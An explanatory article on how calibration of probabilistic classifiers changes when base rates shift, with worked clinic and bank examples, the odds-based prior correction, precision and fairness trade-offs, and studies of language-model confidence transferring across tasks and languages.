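# Transferring Calibration Across Domains Where Base Rates Differ

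## Calibration and what a new base rate does to it

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days she gives a 20% chance, and so on. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a probability, such as a surgeon weighing an operation, a bank pricing a loan, or a company deciding which of a computer model's answers a person should check. Researchers have studied it for about 75 years, and Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major ways of measuring it.

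Calibration is specific to a setting and depends on its base rate, the share of cases that have the property in question. Epidemiologists call this share the prevalence, and machine-learning researchers call it the class prior. A patient with a given cough is less likely to have tuberculosis where the disease is rare than where it is common. A model or a doctor can therefore be calibrated in the source domain, where training or validation took place, but badly miscalibrated in the target domain, where people rely on the predictions. This can happen even if the evidence and the skill in reading it stay the same.

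*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) gives an example. A bank uses a model to sort incoming customer messages, and a person takes over whenever the model's confidence falls below 90%. The bank chose that cut-off using data in which one message in ten was a complaint. After a service outage, four in ten are complaints. The model, the cut-off and the wording of each kind of message have not changed, but a confidence of 90% no longer corresponds to the same probability of being correct. The difference can be calculated exactly, provided that only the base rate has changed.

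### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A hypothetical clinic has 100 patients, 20 of whom have a disease. Three models each assign every patient a probability of having the disease. The patients fall into three groups.

| Group | Patients | Ill | Observed frequency | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 60 | 3 | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Middle risk | 25 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
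| High risk | 15 | 12 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| *Expected calibration error* | | | | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| *AUROC* | | | | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| *Brier score* | | | | 0.093 | 0.119 | 0.160 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B ranks the patients in the same order but halves every probability. Model C gives every patient the clinic's base rate of 20%. It is also perfectly calibrated, since 20% of the patients are ill, but it can't help a doctor choose whom to treat.

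Model C lacks discrimination, the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The clinic has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. Model A ranks the ill patient higher in 1,209 of them and ties in 307, so its AUROC is 0.85. Model B has the same AUROC because halving all the scores doesn't change their order. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the more extreme example of dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100, which would make even women at extreme risk seem safe but leave the AUROC unchanged.

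Their own test data show a milder form of the same combination of accurate ranking and poor calibration. The ADNEX model estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour, it reached an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but there were 23% more malignancies than its probabilities implied.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes miscalibration in one number. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins of similar size, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. For Model B, the gaps are 2.5, 10 and 40 percentage points, and their weighted average is 10 points, or an ECE of 0.10. When there are more than two possible answers, analysts usually apply this procedure only to the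 probability of the model's top answer.

A low ECE is weaker evidence than it looks. Model C has an ECE of zero, and Lane lists this among seven drawbacks of the measure. Another drawback matters when the event is rare. If a model assigns 0.1% to cases that turn out positive 1% of the time, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds less than one percentage point to the ECE. Binning can also hide errors that point in opposite directions, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example in which half the cases in a bin have a prediction of 0.35 and half 0.65, while the true frequency is 0.5 for both halves. Every prediction is off by 0.15, but the bin contributes nothing to the ECE.

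The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains that statisticians trust the score because it is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the predictions equal the true probabilities. A forecaster therefore cannot improve her expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from what she believes.

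The score, however, combines three terms. Lane gives the standard breakdown as reliability (the squared calibration gaps), minus resolution (how far the groups' frequencies spread around the base rate), plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate *b* and equals *b*(1 − *b*), here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Model A scores 0 − 0.0675 + 0.16 = 0.0925. Model B has the same resolution, but its miscalibration adds 0.027 to the score. Model C's reliability and resolution terms are both 0, so it scores 0.16.

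Brier scores from settings with different base rates are not comparable because of the uncertainty term. In Hoessly's example, if the true risk is 10% and a model predicts 20%, the expected score worsens by only 0.01. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the model predicts it perfectly, the expected score worsens by 0.07. A change in the population can thus affect the score much more than an error in the model.

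### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Let *x* stand for the model's inputs for a case, such as symptoms or test results, and *y* for the outcome. The joint distribution of *x* and *y* can differ between the old setting and the new one in several ways, and the arithmetic of base rates applies to only one of them. *Shift Happens* (2021) takes its list of the main kinds of shift from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). Three of these are covariate shift, concept shift and prior probability shift, which many researchers now call label shift.

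Label shift is a change in the base rate, *p*(*y*), that leaves the distribution of cases within each class, *p*(*x* | *y*), unchanged. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) uses the example of an outbreak. During a surge, a person with the symptoms is more likely to have the disease, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers the label shift assumption reasonable in medicine because the outcome, a disease, causes the observed symptoms.

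Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the chance of the outcome for each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a team builds a model of heart-attack risk from age, blood pressure and smoking in a young city, and a retirement town adopts it. The town has far more 75-year-old smokers, but each has the same risk as a comparable person in the city. The base rate of heart attacks is therefore higher in the town, but the model's probabilities are still right. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls this kind of shift "rather benign in principle". This assumes the model has learned the true probabilities. A model that saw few 75-year-olds in training may estimate their risk badly, and *Shift Happens* warns that such a model can still underperform.

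Concept shift is a change in the chance of the outcome for the same kind of case. Suppose a hospital adopts a treatment that halves deaths from sepsis. A patient with given vital signs and blood results now has half the old chance of dying, but a model trained on earlier records still predicts the old chance.

All three could produce the same change in the base rate, so practitioners can correct for the wrong one. If heart attacks are more frequent in the retirement town, raising every prediction to match would spoil a correct model, because its predictions already reflect the residents' ages. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats a shift in the rate of loan defaults as one candidate explanation of miscalibration and tests whether the data fit it. The correction that follows is exact under label shift but needs a separate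 justification in other cases.

### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

The derivation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds of illness given *x* = prior odds × likelihood ratio of *x*

The prior odds are the base rate in odds form, *b* / (1 − *b*). The likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence *x* is among ill people than among healthy ones, *p*(*x* | ill) / *p*(*x* | healthy). Label shift leaves both of those quantities alone, so the likelihood ratio of a given set of symptoms is the same in the source and in the target domain. Write the equation once for each domain, divide one by the other, and the likelihood ratio cancels:

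new odds = old odds × (target prior odds / source prior odds)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so the correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every case, whether the patient's predicted probability is 3% or 97%.

This result can be used without knowing the likelihood ratio. The ratio may depend on thousands of pixels or words in ways that no one could write down, but the old probability already contains it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a version of the formula and pointed out that it lets a classifier trained on one population give correct probabilities in another. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, gave the form for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one,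 then rescales the results to add up to one. Tasche traces an earlier special case, for logistic regression, to 1979 at the latest.

If the base rate falls from 20% to 2%, the prior odds fall from 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204, a factor of 0.0816, or about one twelfth. A patient to whom the model correctly assigned 70% in the old clinic had odds of 2.33. In the new clinic the odds are 2.33 × 0.0816 = 0.19, which is a probability of 16%. Every patient's log-odds fall by 2.5.

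The same constant affects low and high probabilities very differently. A 50% becomes 7.5%, a 90% becomes 42%, and a 99% becomes 89%. To reach 70% in the new clinic, a patient needs evidence that would have meant about 97% in the old one. Dividing every probability by ten because the disease is ten times rarer is a mistake. It turns a 70% from the old clinic into 7%, less than half the right answer. The error is more obvious when the disease is more common in the new clinic, because multiplying can push a probability above 100%, a defect that Tasche notes in the scaling methods of credit-risk departments.

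Suppose Model A is applied to the new clinic's 4,000 patients, 80 of whom are ill. Under label shift, 15% of the ill patients still fall into the low-risk group, 25% into the middle group and 60% into the high-risk group. The healthy patients are also split among the groups in the same proportions as before.

| Model A's probability | Patients | Ill | Observed frequency | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
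| 5% | 2,805 | 12 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 195 | 48 | 25% | 25% |

Without correction, the probabilities add up to 496 expected illnesses, six times the true number, and the ECE rises from zero to 0.10. The Brier score falls from 0.093 to 0.041, but this apparent improvement comes from the uncertainty term, which is smaller at the new base rate of 2%. Predicting 2% for every patient would score 0.020, so the uncorrected model is now worse than no model. After correction, the model scores 0.017, which is better than the constant prediction, though by a smaller margin than in the old clinic.

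When the base rate changes, uncorrected probabilities also lead to worse decisions. A threshold is the score at which a person or a system acts, and it should depend on the harms of the two possible mistakes. Van Calster and colleagues explain a common threshold for ADNEX this way: a surgeon who performs extensive surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. If a model with that threshold moved from a base rate of 20% to one of 2%, an uncorrected score of 10% would correspond to a true risk of 0.9%. A surgeon operating on patients with that score would perform about 110 unnecessary operations for each necessary one while believing the number to be nine. To keep the number at nine or below, the surgeon would have to operate only at uncorrected scores of at least 58%.

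For the bank, the shift is in the opposite direction. A rise in complaints from 10% to 40% of messages multiplies the odds that a message is a complaint by six. Suppose the model only has to separate complaints from everything else, and it classes a message as "not a complaint" with 92% confidence. That is above the cut-off, so no person looks at the message, but after the outage the correct confidence is only 66%.

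Saerens and colleagues measured how much the correction improved accuracy in an artificial task where the truth was known. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases from each of two classes and tested it on sets with other class proportions, averaging over ten runs. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, correcting with the true base rates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%, which removed about four in ten errors without changing the network. At a base rate of 40%, the gain was only 0.2 points. This suggests that small shifts seldom matter to someone who needs only the more likely class, though they can still matter to someone who needs the probability.

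The formula requires the target base rate and a model that is calibrated in the source domain. Users often do not know the target base rate and have to estimate it from unlabelled cases. Calibration is needed because Elkan's theorem concerns true probabilities, so it applies to a model's estimates only if they were correct at the old base rate. The constant shifts miscalibrated estimates without correcting the miscalibration, and a class given probability zero stays at zero under any correction. This is a serious limitation for some current systems. Iqbal and colleagues tested models that return probabilities over a list of options and found that moderate shifts in base rates did less harm than the miscalibration the models already had.

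A single constant is also not enough when the base rate changes by different amounts in different parts of the population, because each part would need its own. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) examined models trained by several methods, including ordinary training, for use across demographic groups. When the base rate shifted at deployment, the gap between the groups in average prediction error grew for every method.

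Some fields, such as speaker verification (deciding whether a recording comes from a particular person), avoid the problem by leaving the base rate out of the model's output. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), speaker verification developers usually do not know the target base rate at training time, so they train systems to output likelihood ratios, and the user supplies the prior odds. The output then has the same meaning in a bank's call centre, where nearly every caller is genuine, as in a criminal investigation. The drawback is that the user has to choose a base rate explicitly.

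### Why the ranking does not change

The correction subtracts 2.5 from every patient's log-odds, which lowers every predicted probability but keeps the patients in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so the correction does not change it.

Another reason the AUROC of an uncorrected model does not change with the base rate is that it compares one ill patient with one healthy patient at a time, so the number of each does not matter. Under label shift, ill patients have the same distribution of scores in the new clinic as in the old one, and so do healthy patients. The clinic with 4,000 patients has 313,600 pairs instead of 1,600, but Model A's AUROC is still 0.85. Tasche states the general result as a proposition and derives a test from it. If the AUROC differs between source and target, the shift cannot have been pure label shift, though with real samples the difference has to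 be larger than chance would produce. An unchanged AUROC does not establish pure label shift, because other kinds of shift can also leave it unchanged.

This stability can mislead someone checking a model in a new setting. A hospital that validates a purchased model by AUROC alone will find the 0.85 that the vendor advertised and conclude that the model has transferred. The ranking has transferred, but the probabilities are too high by a factor of six on average, and any threshold the vendor set on them is wrong.

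### Precision at different base rates

Many tests and alarms give only a flag or no flag instead of a probability, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. A person who receives a flag wants to know the precision, which is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. In medicine, this is called the positive predictive value.

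To get from one to the other, count cases. In a population with base rate *b*, the true positives make up a share *b* × sensitivity of everyone, and the false positives a share (1 − *b*) × false positive rate. Therefore:

precision = (*b* × sensitivity) / (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

Take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and apply it to 10,000 people.

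| Base rate | Ill | Ill and flagged | Healthy but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 2% | 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The test is the same in every row. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because there are always thousands of healthy people, while the number of true alarms shrinks with the disease. This is the earlier correction in odds form, where a flag multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A flag therefore makes illness likely when the base rate is 20%, but still leaves it very unlikely when the base rate is one in a thousand. To keep a precision of 82% at the lowest base rate with the same sensitivity, the test would need a false positive rate of 0.02%, or one healthy person in 5,000 instead of one in 20.

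People without a flag are less likely to be ill when the base rate is lower. At a base rate of 20%, about 2.6% of them are ill, and at 0.1% only about one in 9,500 is. A test can therefore become nearly useless for confirming a disease but remain good for ruling it out. All these figures assume label shift. If ill people in the new population have milder disease than those in the old, the sensitivity may change as well.

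Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the relation so that the false positive rate stands alone:

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

The first factor in the equation is the prior odds, and when it changes, something else has to change too. Precision and the false positive rate can both stay fixed only if sensitivity moves in inverse proportion to the prior odds, which it often can't do. Suppose the base rate in the example doubles from 20% to 40%, and a regulator requires the old precision and false positive rate. Sensitivity would have to drop from 90% to 34%, so the test would miss most of the patients it used to find. If the base rate instead falls to 2%, sensitivity would have to be about 1,100%, which is impossible. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that perfect prediction is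 the exception, since a test that makes no errors has a false positive rate of zero at every base rate.

Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The score's defenders replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the prior odds differed by a factor of 1.6. Even if precision and sensitivity had been equal across the groups, the false positive rates would have differed by that same factor. Sensitivity was also higher for Black defendants, which accounts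 for most of the remaining gap. The equation shows that no adjustment of the score could have equalised precision, sensitivity and the false positive rate at once. It has no bearing on which of them ought to be equal, which is a question about fairness.

The conflict also arises when a single model moves to a new population. Suppose the old clinic treats every patient whose risk is at least 20%. With Model A, it treats the middle and high-risk groups, finds 85% of the ill, and needlessly treats 29% of the healthy. If the new clinic corrects the probabilities and keeps the 20% rule, it treats only the high-risk group, so it finds 60% of the ill and needlessly treats 4% of the healthy. If it skips the correction, it still finds 85% of the ill, but only 6% of the people it treats have the disease. The new clinic therefore can't keep the old error rates and also have a flag for treatment mean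 the same level of risk.

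## How language models' confidence carries across tasks and languages

A language model that rates its own answers is in the same position as the clinic's model. Each answer is a case and correctness is the property being predicted, so the base rate is the model's accuracy on the task. A harder set of questions lowers that base rate even if the questions look much like the old ones.

GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and GSMHard contains the same problems with larger numbers. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that the small open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of questions correctly on GSM8K but only 35% on GSMHard. The prior odds of a correct answer therefore fall from 4.7 to 0.54. If nothing else changes, an answer that deserves 90% confidence on GSM8K deserves 51% on GSMHard.

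"Nothing else changes" is the label shift assumption, which means that the spread of confidence scores among correct answers is the same on both sets, as is the spread among wrong answers. In practice the scores may also fall when the questions get harder. If they fall by the right amount, the probabilities are already correct, like those of the heart-attack model in the retirement town, and correcting for the base rate would make them wrong. Whether the correction helps therefore depends largely on how far the scores already move when accuracy changes.

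When a calibrated score moves to a harder task under pure label shift, its ECE is at most the difference between the old and new accuracies. Every probability is now too high, so the ECE equals average confidence minus the new accuracy. Average confidence starts at the old accuracy and cannot rise, because wrong answers, which tend to have lower scores, are now more common. The ECE reaches the limit only if right answers score no higher on average than wrong ones. The same limit holds for a move to an easier task. If the ECE is clearly larger, something other than the base rate has changed.

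### Confidence signals and how they become probabilities

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and these probabilities are the confidence signal that takes the least computation to obtain. An analyst can average them over the whole response or over only the final answer. Ma and colleagues found that using the whole response gave a lower ECE for all 15 pairs of model and dataset they tested. The final answer's probability is a poor guide because a number that follows from the preceding reasoning can have a probability near 1 even when that reasoning is wrong. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True".

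Stated confidence is a number the model writes, such as "90%". Agreement between samples is the share of answers that match when the model answers the same question several times independently. A probe is a small predictor, often a single linear layer, that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong.

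Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, compared several of these signals in Qwen3-8B, another small open model, after further training on mathematics. Its accuracy was between 60% and 64% on five mathematical benchmarks and about 31% on five sets of factual questions.

| Signal | Average confidence, maths | Average confidence, facts | ECE, maths | ECE, facts | AUROC, maths | AUROC, facts |
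|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 97% | 91% | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Token probabilities | 72% | 87% | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 98% | 82% | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between samples | 74% | 63% | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Accuracy halved, but the token probabilities rose, and no other confidence signal fell by nearly as much as accuracy. Agreement among the answers did best on both kinds of question, but it required generating ten answers to each.

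Most raw signals need a map that turns the score into a probability of being correct. Analysts usually fit this map on answers already known to be right or wrong. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of the score by one number and adds another, while temperature scaling only multiplies. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the answers by score, pools neighbours wherever accuracy would otherwise go down, and gives each pool its observed accuracy. A probe has a map built in, since its last step adds a constant and converts the result into a probability.

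When fitted by the standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression both produce probabilities whose average over the fitting data equals the accuracy on that data. The fitted calibration map therefore incorporates the source domain's base rate. In Platt scaling, a correction for label shift would change only the intercept, the constant added to the scaled score.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, fit a calibration map without knowing which answers are correct. They generate two answers to each question, record only whether the two match, and run isotonic regression on the matches. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but the share of matches among many answers with similar scores estimates how often the model would repeat such an answer. This repeat rate is a good substitute for correctness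 only where the model's repeated answers are usually right. In 36 combinations of model and task, agreement tracked accuracy. In Ni and colleagues' factual questions, however, average agreement was 63% and accuracy was 31%, so a map fitted to agreement there would have been badly overconfident.

### Between an easier and a harder set of problems

Ma and colleagues tested whether a calibration map fitted on GSM8K works on GSMHard, and the reverse. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B answered 94% of GSM8K and 70% of GSMHard correctly.

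| Model | Map fitted on | Map used on | Difference in accuracy | ECE with no map | ECE, isotonic map | ECE, temperature map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GSM8K | GSMHard | 47 points | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama | GSMHard | GSM8K | 47 points | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen | GSM8K | GSMHard | 24 points | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen | GSMHard | GSM8K | 24 points | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |

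Maps from the easier set improved calibration on the harder one, while three of the four transfers in the other direction made calibration worse. This apparent asymmetry comes mostly from differences in the error before any map was applied. With the isotonic map, the remaining error is similar in both directions, at 0.413 and 0.355 for Llama and 0.264 and 0.304 for Qwen.

The accuracies explain most of this. The raw scores are close to 100% on both sets, so the error without a map is roughly the share of wrong answers, about 65% for Llama on GSMHard and 18% on GSM8K. If a score is nearly constant, an isotonic map can do little more than replace it with the accuracy of the source set. As expected, the remaining error is close to the difference in accuracy between the two sets, which is 0.47 for Llama and 0.24 for Qwen. Qwen's figures are slightly above the limit for pure label shift, but the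 maps also had some error on their own sets, and the GSMHard test had only 400 questions.

A map fitted on the easier set, GSM8K, helps on the harder set because it lowers Llama's confidence from near 100% to about 82%, which is closer to its true accuracy of 35%. A map fitted on the harder set lowers confidence on GSM8K from near 100% to near 35%, which is further from the true accuracy of 82% than the raw scores were. The exception in the table, Qwen's temperature map, did no harm because temperature scaling only divides the log-odds and adds no constant, so scores extremely close to 100% stay high even after a large reduction in their log-odds.

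When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's isotonic calibration map to Llama's scores, the ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.624. The two models' accuracies on GSM8K differ by only 11 points, which is too little to explain the increase. Qwen's answer probabilities are packed so tightly near 100% that its map probably had little basis for adjusting the lower scores that are common for Llama. A map therefore depends on the scale of the scores as well as on the base rate.

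### A probe carried from French to other languages

Translated questions separate the two influences better, because the subject matter stays the same. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) trained a probe on a model's answers to French questions and used it, without further training, on answers in English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The probe applies a linear layer to a weighted average of the activations from all the model's layers. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on two sets of questions available in all six languages: MKQA, with up to 5,237 short factual questions per language, and 4,215 exam questions from Global-MMLU, converted from multiple choice to open questions. GPT-4.1 models marked the answers.

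The results below are for Qwen3 8B, with the probe reading the activations at the end of the answer.

| Language | Accuracy, MKQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, Global-MMLU | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French (source) | 18% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.20 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
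| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The French probe kept some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in every language. This ability fell roughly with linguistic distance, most clearly when compared with that of a probe trained on the target language. On MKQA, the French probe's AUROC was only 0.01 below the Spanish probe's in Spanish, but in Japanese it was 0.64, compared with 0.87 for a Japanese probe. Kyriakou and colleagues then repeated the experiment with each of the six languages as the source. Discrimination again carried over best between languages of the same family and script. Calibration did not follow linguistic distance, and they report that it depended more on how close the model's accuracy was in the two languages. They attribute the loss of discrimination to covariate shift in the activations and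 the loss of calibration to the change in base rate.

The first half of that explanation fits the numbers better than the second. Qwen's accuracy on Global-MMLU is only 5 points lower in Russian than in French. With the probe's French error of 0.16 added, pure label shift could produce an ECE of about 0.21 at most, but the observed ECE is 0.42. Llama in Spanish is a more extreme case. On MKQA, its accuracy is 3 points lower than in French, but the ECE rises from 0.11 to 0.54. On Global-MMLU, the ECE falls from 0.15 in French to 0.12 in Spanish.

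A probe trained on English shows the reported pattern more clearly. For Llama on MKQA, accuracy falls from 38% in English to 26% in Polish, 17% in Russian and 14% in Japanese, while the ECE rises from 0.13 to 0.41, 0.52 and 0.68. Even here, the base rate alone can't explain the size of the errors, since it could account for an ECE of only about 0.4 in Japanese.

One possible cause is that the activations for a new language differ from the French ones by a roughly constant amount. The probe's log-odds would then be off by a similar constant for nearly every answer, which would ruin the calibration while preserving the ranking. This error would look the same as an uncorrected base rate, but its size need not be related to accuracy. Consistent with this, Llama's ECE in Spanish was 0.20 when the probe read the activations at the end of the question and 0.54 when it read them at the end of the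 answer, although the questions, answers and accuracy were the same.

We can't tell from the study how much of the error comes from accuracy, because nobody varied accuracy within a single language. Accuracy tends to be lower in languages that are less related to English and presumably less common in the training data, so these influences are hard to separate with six languages. Researchers could test this directly by choosing questions so that accuracy is equal in French and Russian, or by applying the base-rate correction and measuring the remaining error. The accuracies are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-4.1 marked the answers. Its marks matched those of native speakers for 90% of a sample, but they were less reliable in Japanese, where nearly all the mistakes were correct answers marked as wrong.

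### From mathematics to facts

Several groups have trained models to state their confidence on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, and then tested them on factual questions. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Their model states one probability of success before reasoning and another after answering. The reward compares the first with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question, and the second with whether this answer was correct. For comparison, they trained another model with CoCA-lite, a simplified version of an earlier method, to state its confidence only before reasoning.

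The table gives results for a model with 30 billion parameters. TriviaQA has trivia questions, GPQA has difficult science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that the model almost always gets wrong.

| Test | CoCA-lite: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | CALIBER: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (source) | 83% | 0.023 | 0.51 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA | 62% | 0.183 | 0.50 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.86 |
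| GPQA | 61% | 0.190 | 0.57 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.756 | 0.49 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.67 |

The two methods are equally well calibrated on mathematics, but CoCA-lite achieves this by stating nearly the same confidence every time, like Model C in the clinic. Its calibration errors on the other datasets come almost entirely from the change in base rate. Compared with mathematics, its accuracy is 21 points lower on both TriviaQA and GPQA and 78 points lower on SimpleQA, and its ECE on each dataset is within three points of the drop in accuracy.

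CALIBER's calibration errors are much smaller than its falls in accuracy of 25, 24 and 77 points, so its stated confidence must have fallen much of the way on its own. On SimpleQA it was still off by 40 points. In an experiment with the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two rewards, so that each stated probability was trained on the other's target. The swap made a negligible difference to ECE on mathematics (0.024 with it and 0.028 without), but on SimpleQA ECE was 0.529 with the swap and 0.296 without. Good calibration in the source domain did not show which version would transfer, which is a warning for anyone who plans to use a model elsewhere.

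Ni and colleagues' method, CoCal, trains a small separate network to predict from a language model's activations whether its answers are correct, without changing those answers. The network is trained on the model's attempts at about 40,000 mathematical problems, collected throughout the model's reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy fell from 64% on mathematics to 31% on factual questions, but the ECE of one version of CoCal barely changed, from 0.103 to 0.104. That version's average confidence was within four points of accuracy on two of the factual sets, but on a third it was 44% when accuracy was 57%. Discrimination carried over less well. The AUROC of a second version, which was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, fell from 0.896 to 0.726.

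The same network trained only on answers from the finished model did worse on facts, with an ECE of 0.176. Ni and colleagues attribute CoCal's better result to the wider range of successes and failures in its data. Early attempts fail more often than later ones, so CoCal's data also cover a range of base rates, which may partly explain the difference.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) transferred a Platt map, which has only two fitted parameters, between domains. Their system uses the resulting probability to choose hedging phrases such as "probably" and rewrites the answer with them. They fitted the map on one of three sets (exam questions, reading comprehension, or questions that invite common misconceptions) and applied it to the other two. Calibration error, averaged across five models, fell by between 12% and 62% for every pair of sets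 and every confidence signal.

These reductions are relative, so they show that a borrowed map was better than none, not that the result was well calibrated. Llama's map from GSM8K likewise cut the error on GSMHard by a third but left it at 0.41. Yeh and colleagues say that a borrowed map works if the model is miscalibrated in the same direction in both domains. However, Llama was overconfident on both sets, and its map from GSMHard still failed on GSM8K, because the size of the correction matters too. A correction in the right direction reduces the average error only if it is less than twice as large as it should be, and this map lowered Llama's confidence by more than three times the necessary amount.

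Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, reports a failure across a similar shift in domain. Kale first trained a probe on activations from after the model had answered, then trained a second predictor to reproduce that probe's estimates from activations before the answer, so that confidence could be estimated without generating one. On factual questions, this closed 55% of the gap in ECE between probes that use activations from before the answer and those that use activations from after it. The predictors also transferred to unseen benchmarks within factual recall, logic or mathematics, though with only small gains in mathematics. They did "substantially worse" between these domains, such as from facts to mathematics. Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers exceeded 65% of a set, which limits the difference in accuracy between sets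 to 30 points. Differing base rates are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

How much two subjects differ does not predict whether confidence transfers between them. CoCal succeeded and Kale's predictors failed when tested across mathematics and factual questions, while Llama's French probe had one of its largest errors on the same questions in Spanish. CoCal had the advantage of using activations from the whole answer and being trained on attempts at tens of thousands of problems, whereas Kale's predictors used only the question and were trained on at most about a thousand examples per dataset. Ni and colleagues also judge success differently from Kale. They mainly compare CoCal with other methods on the new questions, while Kale compares transfer between domains with transfer within them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

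## Correcting for a new base rate without new labels

The odds correction requires the target base rate, which the user sometimes already knows. For example, if researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people for a case-control study, the source base rate for a model trained on that data is 50%. A disease registry may provide the true rate in the population where doctors will use the model.

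Any error in the assumed base rate affects every prediction. If the new clinic assumed a base rate of 4% when the true rate was 2%, the prior odds would roughly double, and so would every patient's odds. The patient whose probability should fall from 70% to 16% would get 28% instead.

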